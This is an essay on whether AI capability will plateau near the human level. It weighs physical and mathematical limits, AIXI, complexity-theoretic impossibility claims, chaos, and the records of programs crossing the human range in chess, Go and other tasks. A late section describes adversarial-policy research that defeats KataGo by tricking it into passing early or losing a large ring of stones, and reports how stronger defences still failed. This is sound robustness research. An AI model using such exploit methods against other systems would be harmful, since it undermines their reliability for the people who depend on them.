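This helps to explain why Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. Once one system can do an expert's work, its owners can run as many copies as they can afford. A hundred thousand fast, well-coordinated copies might meet the DeepMind group's definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts, even if no copy were cleverer than the best human expert. The argument is strong for collectives if a single system first reaches expert level in everything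 the work requires, but it is weaker for individual systems, because speed and copying don't guarantee better ideas. Genewein and colleagues also concede that analogue devices such as brains could in principle use less energy than digital systems.

### Are humans the least intelligent species that could do this?

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that humans are probably closer to the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation than to the smartest possible one. Intelligence evolves slowly and technology develops quickly, so the first species clever enough to start such a civilisation should build it before evolving to be much cleverer.

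The fossil record only partly fits this. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, hominin brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres to between 1,350 and 1,500 in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains of roughly modern size lived for a long time without starting a civilisation.

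Bostrom's argument can still hold despite this delay if people didn't become much more intelligent during it. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* says that relative brain size plateaued after a last increase, which came largely from bodies getting smaller. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that average brain size has fallen by about 10% in the last 10,000 years. But brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, for example, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres.

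The plateau is also a problem for the argument, because if brains stopped growing long before civilisation began, civilisation didn't interrupt their growth. The disadvantages of a larger brain may have grown to equal the benefits, at a level of intelligence that could have been well above the minimum for technology. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and never farmed, but that could be because they weren't quite clever enough, because their groups were too small or because the climate was wrong. Humans may well be near the minimum, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Even if they are, they could also be near the maximum for their kind of brain, so the argument needs separate evidence that much greater intelligence is possible.

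### What differences between people show

Genetics provides some of that evidence. Intelligence depends on a very large number of DNA variants, each with a tiny effect, and nobody has the favourable version of all of them. Suppose 10,000 variants matter, their effects are equal and add up, and each person has a 50% chance of having the better version of each. A person with every better version would then be 100 standard deviations above the average (√N for N variants), while the best of 8 billion people would be only about 6 above it. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued along these lines in 2014 that humans far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived are genetically possible.

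The figure of 100 shouldn't be taken literally. Researchers have seen the effects roughly add up only among ordinary people, and an IQ score has no clear meaning so far outside the range of the test. Variants that are harmless separately might also cause harm in combination. Selective breeding can change a trait greatly but also do harm. Meat chickens, for example, now reach about four times the weight of 1950s birds at the same age, but many have leg and heart problems. So even the human design probably allows for more intelligence than the most intelligent living person has, though nobody knows how much more.

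The least and most intelligent people have almost identical brains, so a small change in design seems to make a large difference. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this doesn't mean improving a machine must be easy too, or that AI should pass quickly from one level to the other. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic can repair one of these in an afternoon, but that doesn't help an engineer whose own first car can hardly move.

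People may differ in intelligence for a similar reason. New mutations constantly damage the genes that build the brain, and natural selection removes the most harmful ones. The balance between the two would produce a spread of intelligence whether a better brain was easy or hard to design. So if harmful mutations cause most of the spread, the spread is almost no evidence of how hard it is to improve AI. Grace allows for an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain. Spread from other causes might also be better evidence.

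One reader asked whether computers might quickly become better versions of a single design, the way a broken rocket car does when it is repaired. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has designed, so it would be strange if it were a broken copy of something better. Her reply is less convincing for neural networks, because developers can often get a much more capable system by training the same design for longer on more data.

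## Mathematical and physical limits on intelligence

Machines don't share the brain's need for food or its slow nerve fibres, but some limits apply to anything that thinks. No signal travels faster than light, and no procedure can work out, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever finish running. Such a limit helps predict where AI progress will stop only if it is real and lies near the human level. If it lies much higher, machines could far surpass people before reaching it.

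Genewein and colleagues list the main candidate limits on intelligence: the laws of physics, the time that experiments take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, imperfect measurements, problems that take too long to compute, and questions that are logically impossible to answer. They expect a superintelligence to face all of these limits, but say it is hard to tell from them whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

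### Energy, speed and size

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, assumes ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold before reaching the limit.

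The brain is far less energy-efficient than Landauer's principle allows. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, about 600,000 times less than the maximum. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that erase information, so engineers might get around it with reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, although nobody has built a useful one.

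Bremermann's limit, named after the physicist Hans Bremermann, combines Einstein's relation between mass and energy with quantum mechanics. It allows a kilogram of matter to process at most about 10^50 bits a second. The brain's estimated speed is more than 30 orders of magnitude lower. No practical computer will come close to the limit either, because engineering problems, such as keeping the machine solid, will stop designers much sooner. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram laptop working at the physical maximum would be a ball of plasma at about a billion degrees.

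The speed of light limits how large a single mind can be if its parts have to work closely together. Light takes eight minutes to get from the Sun to the Earth, so a machine spread around the Sun couldn't think as one system at human speed. Its parts would work more like separate minds that send each other messages.

### How much room remains

Forethought's note adds up the possible gains in effective compute from software, chips and the number of chips in use.

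| Source of improvement | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Chip technology | 2 with current methods, 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | 5 with solar power collected on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's output |
| **All three, near Landauer's limit** | **23 with solar power collected on Earth, 32 with all the Sun's output** |

The production figure can be reconstructed by multiplying two factors. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. The product is 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

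The software figure is much less certain. Forethought starts from 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime and guesses that developers would train GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, with 10^29. If GPT-6 turned out about as capable as a person, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought then adds another four to ten orders because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution doesn't plan ahead, which gives a range of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle. The first five orders depend on that assumption about capability, and the rest is informed guesswork. Forethought itself describes the method as rough. Even if software had no room to improve, chips and terrestrial solar power would still provide 11 orders of magnitude.

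Physics leaves plenty of room for more computing, but it is much harder to say how much intelligence that computing would add. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so 23 orders of magnitude would last 23 years at that pace. If each tenfold increase added only a little ability, progress could look like a plateau long before computing reached its physical limits.

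Some people expect hardware to stop AI near the human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on a discussion forum, predicts that hardware limits will start to constrain AI once it reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Its main evidence is the slowdown of Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The slowdown is real, but it doesn't depend on how much people know. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, AI would lose one source of progress at whatever level it had reached by then. Developers could still improve their algorithms and use more chips.

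Past growth can't reveal the ceiling either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve, which follows an equation such as:

growth rate of A = kA × (1 − A/K)

Here A is capability, k sets the growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is 1% slower than a pure exponential, a difference far too small to detect in AI data. A steady trend is therefore compatible with a ceiling a hundred or a trillion times above the present level. Ord makes a similar point about models in which capability shoots up to infinity. He doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and expects such a model to fail near some upper bound that the model doesn't specify.

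### The highest possible score

The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, and AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, achieves it by definition. AIXI begins with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates the weights after each observation. Before it acts, it considers where every possible course of action would lead under each hypothesis, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

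A simple case shows why no learner can do much better. Suppose a 100-bit program produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and a predictor always bets on the digit favored by the programs with more total weight. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the true program's weight of 2^(−100), so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

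People are well below this standard in at least some environments. A program that prints the binary digits of pi might take a thousand bits, so the ideal predictor would make at most about a thousand mistakes, however many digits it predicted. Someone who didn't know where the digits came from would probably still be guessing after a lifetime of seeing them. However, this example is only weak evidence about how far people fall short on useful tasks.

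No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require working out what every program does, including those that run forever. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. A computer could run this version in principle, but each extra bit of allowed length doubles the work, so allowing programs 20 bits longer makes it about a million times slower.

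Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a design for a combustion engine. They see a partial link to practice, because training a large model to predict enormous amounts of varied data can be viewed as a crude approximation of AIXI's predictor. This lends some support to the idea that current methods could go well past the human level, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

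AIXI has other limitations as a guide. It is the best agent on average over all computable environments, but a specialised system can beat it on any particular set of tests. It also can't model itself, because it isn't computable and its hypotheses cover only computable things. The theory proves that better algorithms can keep moving towards the top of the scale, but it doesn't show what resources each improvement would require.

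### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. Many important problems seem to be intractable, and a faster computer helps little with them. If a puzzle with n switches takes 2^n steps, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more switches in the same time.

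The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* collects dozens of theorems about what machines can't decide, learn or predict. If the brain is a computer, most of them would apply equally to people. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI or people can do, because its theorems mainly concern exact, fully general solutions to problems that grow without limit.

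The worst cases of a problem may be too hard to solve, but the cases people care about usually have structure that a program can exploit. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different trips, and no known method is fast in every case. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. For a map of 1.9 million places around the world, programs have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

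When people already come close to the best possible solution, greater intelligence can't improve much on their results. For example, people who draw a route through a few dozen points by eye usually come within about 10% of the shortest, so no superintelligence could shorten their routes by much more than that. Machines have a much bigger advantage on a map with thousands of points, so the room for improvement depends on the size of the task as well as the kind of task.

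Some sceptics argue that minds get harder to design as they get more intelligent. The rate is a guess, but if the work needed grows with the square of the new mind's intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could, with the same effort they used, produce one only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, which is less intelligent than itself. But the machine could improve its own design rather than start from nothing. Even on the sceptics' assumption, more time or more copies of the machine would allow further progress, so their argument implies that progress would slow rather than stop.

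### A proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim a much stronger result. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but they say they have proved that nobody can produce one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

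They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the behaviours people show in them, all free of errors. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance:

probability that the program's behaviour is human-like ≥ chance + ε(n)

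Here n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, ε can be 1/n², which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, on the standard but unproven assumption that certain famous problems have no fast solution. The argument then runs as follows:

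1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her low standard.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give her method the puzzle's examples in place of human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none exists.
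5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language. They describe current systems as "decoys" that seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough.

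Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument fails at its second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the examples used in the proof may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour easily and still fail on an arbitrary puzzle. The proof holds only if her method must work on every set of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

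Guerzhoy shows that the proof's mathematics doesn't depend on anything specific to people. Replacing human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, would "prove" that no program can learn to sort them, though programs have done so since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy sees two main obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task, as the design of some neural networks suits natural images. One might try to base a proof on a part of human behaviour that is truly unlearnable, such as scrambling messages by hand with a secret key. No learner could predict the results without the key, but neither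 could other people, so this would make AGI impossible only in a sense that nobody cares about.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) uses the dispute to illustrate why sceptics should say exactly which kind of limit they mean, such as a task that no computer can do or one that takes too long. Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the proof, though he adds that he hasn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some reason that the proof doesn't capture.

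A simpler objection is that children learn to behave like people within about 20 years, from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia has. At least one physical learner can therefore learn humanlike behavior if it starts in the right state. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution supplied the starting state, and that finding another one may be intractable. That is a fair reply, but it depends on how hard the brain was to evolve, which their theorem does not address.

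Even a valid proof of the theorem would also leave open whether machines can outperform people, because it would show only that machines can't imitate them. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing like them.

### The limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. If the first measurement is off by e, the forecast stays useful for:

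number of days = log₂(E / e)

If the starting error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable error, the forecast lasts ten days, because ten daily doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds about ten days, so the first would extend the forecast to 20 days and the second to 30.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements add five days, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches ten days. Many meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, and the best forecasts already have some skill ten days ahead. This is a real limit, and it is close to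 what people achieve with supercomputers.

Chaos narrows the advantage of greater intelligence, because thinking harder about a measurement doesn't make it more accurate. A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model and learn more from the same data, but once the model is good, the remaining error comes from the instruments. If wars, elections and markets are partly chaotic, a superintelligence may foresee them only a little further ahead than a well-informed person.

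How much limits on prediction matter depends on the goal. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. A pilot doesn't need to know next week's gusts to land safely, because she can correct for each one as it comes. A machine that reacts quickly or chooses plans that work in many possible futures could therefore do much better than people without seeing further ahead. And a trader who predicts tomorrow's prices slightly better than everyone else can become very rich.

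Poor predictability also slows research. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments in real time on systems that can't be simulated precisely enough, such as living organisms and economies. A ten-year study of ageing would still take ten years, though a better designer might need fewer studies.

### Can people understand everything?

David Deutsch, who thinks AGI must wait for a theory of general intelligence, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He links this to the universality of computers, any of which can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. On this view, an AGI would be a person too, and so a universal explainer. It could exceed us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to increase our own.

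A person may be able to follow a machine's reasoning in principle but not in practice. If a machine had an idea after one second of thought at 10^15 operations a second, someone working through the same operations with a pencil, at one a second, would need about 32 million years. Even then she might not understand the idea, just as a student can check every line of a proof without seeing why it works.

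Universal machines also differ in the methods they use, not just in speed and memory. To put a million names in alphabetical order, a computer that compares every pair needs about 500 billion comparisons, while one with identical hardware and a better method needs about 20 million. Deutsch could reply that people can learn the better method, as programmers did. But people can't replace their brains' learning method the way engineers can replace a machine's.

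Deutsch may still be right that humans could eventually understand any truth. That would limit how strange a superintelligence could become, but it wouldn't rule out a machine that makes a century's worth of discoveries in a week.

### Does intelligence have an optimum?

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for tests of how well a system works out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, has argued that there is a ceiling on intelligence. His 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* holds that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He says people with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and infers that their circumstances must be holding them back. He concludes that a cleverer brain in the same circumstances wouldn't get much further.

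Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded, as LeCun does, that intelligence is always specialised. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied later that year that we live in one orderly universe, where a method that looks for order will do better than one that doesn't. *Impossibility Results in AI* lists later theorems showing that, for some classes of problem, some methods do better than others on average.

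Yudkowsky also pointed out that a chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by human culture, still doesn't learn science, so the brain makes an enormous difference when the environment stays the same. Chollet's evidence about IQ covers only the narrow range of differences between people. Chollet is partly right about circumstances, because a machine without laboratories or data couldn't make progress either, but companies are working to give their machines both.

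Chollet's second argument comes from his definition of intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. An efficiency has a maximum, so intelligence defined this way has one too. More recently he has compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He grants that even clever people aren't at the maximum, and that machines will have more speed and memory, although he thinks people can get much of the same benefit from tools.

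Mathematics supports his claim that an optimum exists. If a patient has one of 1,000 equally likely diseases, a doctor who relies on yes-or-no tests needs at least about ten on average, however intelligent the doctor is, because each test can at best halve the list. A good doctor may already be close to the optimum, but someone trying to predict the digits of pi without recognising them is far from it. Nobody has measured how close humans are to the optimum across the tasks that matter.

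Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Even if that efficiency has a maximum, the maximum would not limit what machines can do. A system that learned as efficiently as a person, but from a million times as much experience, would be no more intelligent by this definition but vastly more capable, and most forecasts of superintelligence are about capability.

### Is there a single scale to climb?

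Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is many separate abilities rather than one quantity. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of thousands of buried nuts better than a person could. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He also expects trade-offs between abilities, so no design can be best at everything, and he asks why the limit of intelligence couldn't be close to the human level.

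The jagged profiles of AI systems support Kelly's main claim. But even without a single scale of intelligence, one mind can be superior to another by being better on every dimension. The DeepMind group defines superintelligence in a similar way, as superiority on virtually all tasks. Trade-offs don't rule that out. Computer designers have to balance speed, memory, size and power consumption, yet a modern phone beats a 1985 supercomputer on all four. Kelly is right that nobody has disproved that the limit of intelligence is close to the human level, but he gives no particular reason to expect it there.

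A few weeks before Kelly's essay, Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and several colleagues published a parody of such arguments, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). It gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. One claims that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or some combination. This reasoning must be wrong, because ships and cranes are larger than people. Machines can far exceed people in a quantity even if it has many dimensions and vague boundaries.

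The parody shows that a form of argument is bad, but it doesn't show that intelligence resembles size. Adding steel reliably makes a ship larger. Whether adding computing power and data makes a mind more intelligent just as reliably is an empirical question.

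## How machines passed the human range in single tasks

On some tasks, programs have now crossed the whole human range, from a beginner to the best living person. If machines tend to stall near the human level, their progress should have slowed as they caught up with the best people. The research group AI Impacts has worked out how long several of these crossings took.

Chess has the longest good record. Players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. A 1957 program played at roughly 800, although that figure comes from a graph with no stated source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, so programs gained an average of about 43 points a year while crossing the human range. Over the next 14 years the top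 program's rating rose to 3558, or about 47 points a year. The difference between the two rates means little, because hardware and opponents changed a lot in that time. But chess programs clearly didn't stall at the human level.

The dates for other tasks are rougher.

| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956: probably beats novices | 1994: draws with the world champion | 38 |
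| Chess | 1957: has a beginner's rating | 2006: has a higher rating than any person | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: beats beginners | 2017: beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996: slightly worse than a specialist | 2016: about as good as eight specialists | 20 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beats a new player | 2018: beats a strong professional | 20 |
| Image classification | 2012: beats untrained people | 2015: beats one trained person | 3 |

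AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures the time from Arthur Samuel of IBM's television demonstration of his program to a match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. It is unclear how well Samuel's program played. Chinook and Tinsley drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer. The draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as the best human player, but not that it was better.

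The end date for Go is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, a new version trained only by playing itself could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that if the May version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him in more than half.

The StarCraft dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The starting date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is based on a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AlphaStar hadn't necessarily passed the champion. Its apparent skill also depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than human hands can.

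In detecting diabetic retinopathy, the 1996 program was already close to the top of the human range. It caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy patients, while the average specialist caught 82% and cleared 95%. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives the time to cross the rest of the range as about ten years, but the programs compared are from 1996 and 2016, which are 20 years apart.

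Machines crossed the human range in image classification in only three years, partly because the range was so narrow. Few people practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so there is no world champion to compare machines with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the lower level on a test of five people, whose median score was 81% with five guesses per picture. The upper level was the 94.9% score (a 5.1% error rate) of one person who had studied the categories. Someone who had trained for ten years, as chess professionals do, might have stayed ahead of machines for longer.

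In most of these tasks, machines took decades to cross the human range. This counts against the idea that the distance between a dull person and a genius is so small that machines will cross it almost at once. Grace had already argued that the similarity of human brains doesn't support this idea. The pace can vary a lot within the range, though. AlphaGo first beat a professional on even terms in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie only 19 months later. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* warns that the pattern may differ for general intelligence, because training affects it less. A chess champion differs from a beginner mainly through years of practice, so the range in chess may be unusually wide.

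### How far above people the programs play

The Elo system converts a gap in ratings into an expected result. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The best chess program of 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's record, so at his peak he could expect to score about 2% against it, or one draw and 24 losses in 25 games. This estimate is approximate because people and programs are rated on separate lists.

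Handicap games measure the gap more directly. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 fast games against a version of the program Leela Chess Zero that started each game without one of its knights. He lost 14–2, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win. When Leela started without a rook instead, Nakamura still lost 9.5–4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match only when the program started without its queen.

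A strong engine with an extra knight would win almost every game against any opponent. Nakamura lost most of his games from positions that good play should win, so much of the gap comes from human mistakes. He had only a few minutes per game, which made those mistakes more likely. But in November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and most of them started a rook ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that even these conditions no longer guarantee a master the win. By March 2026 the project was offering bigger handicaps, including a queen in exchange for a knight (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

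The margin in Go looks smaller, at least when the person has plenty of time. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The handicap is worth about 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones.

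The conditions helped Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in faster online games with the same handicap, the program FineArt beats professionals about 90% of the time. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match he had called winning an even game "currently impossible", as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports.

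Shin had spent months studying KataGo. The commentator Park Jung-sang, also a professional, thought that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. AI Impacts similarly suspects that Carlsen's record rating would have been lower if he had not had chess programs to learn from. So the human level can rise after machines pass it, although in neither game has it risen fast enough for people to catch up.

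### Tasks with little or no headroom

A machine can't play noughts and crosses better than a competent person, and it can play draughts, a far more complicated game, only slightly better than the best human players. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved draughts, meaning they found a way for either side to guarantee a draw from the starting position. The champion Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in four decades, so a perfect program could rarely have beaten him.

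Draughts is solved, so a program can reach the best possible result against a perfect player, but AI Impacts points out that it could still get better at beating people who make mistakes. The handicap games in chess depend on this skill. A program that starts without a knight would probably lose to perfect replies whatever it played, so it must choose moves that its opponent is likely to answer badly.

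Scores with a maximum can make progress look slower than it is. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim. A program that improves from 96% to 98% correct gains only two points, but it makes half as many mistakes. On a logarithmic scale, error rates fell at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012, when neural networks became the main method.

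How researchers mark a test can also create a false ceiling near the human level. In the studies of diabetic eye disease, the correct answer is whatever a group of specialists agrees on. If a program spots early damage that the whole group missed, the test counts this as an error. No program can score better than perfect agreement with the specialists, however well it reads the images. A plateau on such a test wouldn't show that machines had reached their limit.

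### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

A program can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that no strong player would have. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. It could also check how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position.

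Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won almost every game when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

The second attacker exploits a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched far more, enough to take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet amateurs can easily beat the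 attacker, because it plays badly against anyone who doesn't fall for the trick.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

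Rankings usually rely on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Grace's calculation about AlphaGo and Ke Jie relies on the same assumption. It is reasonable when all the players are trying to play good Go, but it can fail badly when one of them has trained to exploit another.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding games that start from ring positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether stronger defences would hold:

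- **More training on ring positions.** A new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched heavily.
- **An arms race.** They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, then won 81% of its games at a moderate level of search.
- **A different kind of neural network.** They built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It had the same weakness.

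The suspected cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely face the positions that would expose its mistake.

The attacks are a harsher test than any person faces, because nobody can play a human professional millions of times while preventing him from learning. But a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably recognize the threat in the next game, whereas KataGo learns nothing between games unless its developers retrain it. KataGo kept improving in ordinary play, so the attacks don't show that Go programs have reached a ceiling. But they make it harder for these programs to meet a definition of superintelligence like the DeepMind group's, which requires a system to outperform people reliably.

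### Moravec's paradox

In 1957 a program could play chess like a beginner, decades before any program could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, even though people regard chess as a sign of great intelligence. Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children*. Engineers found it fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around.

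His explanation is that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Brains do these things so well that people don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people are probably not very good at it, so it feels hard to them and simple machines can compete. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

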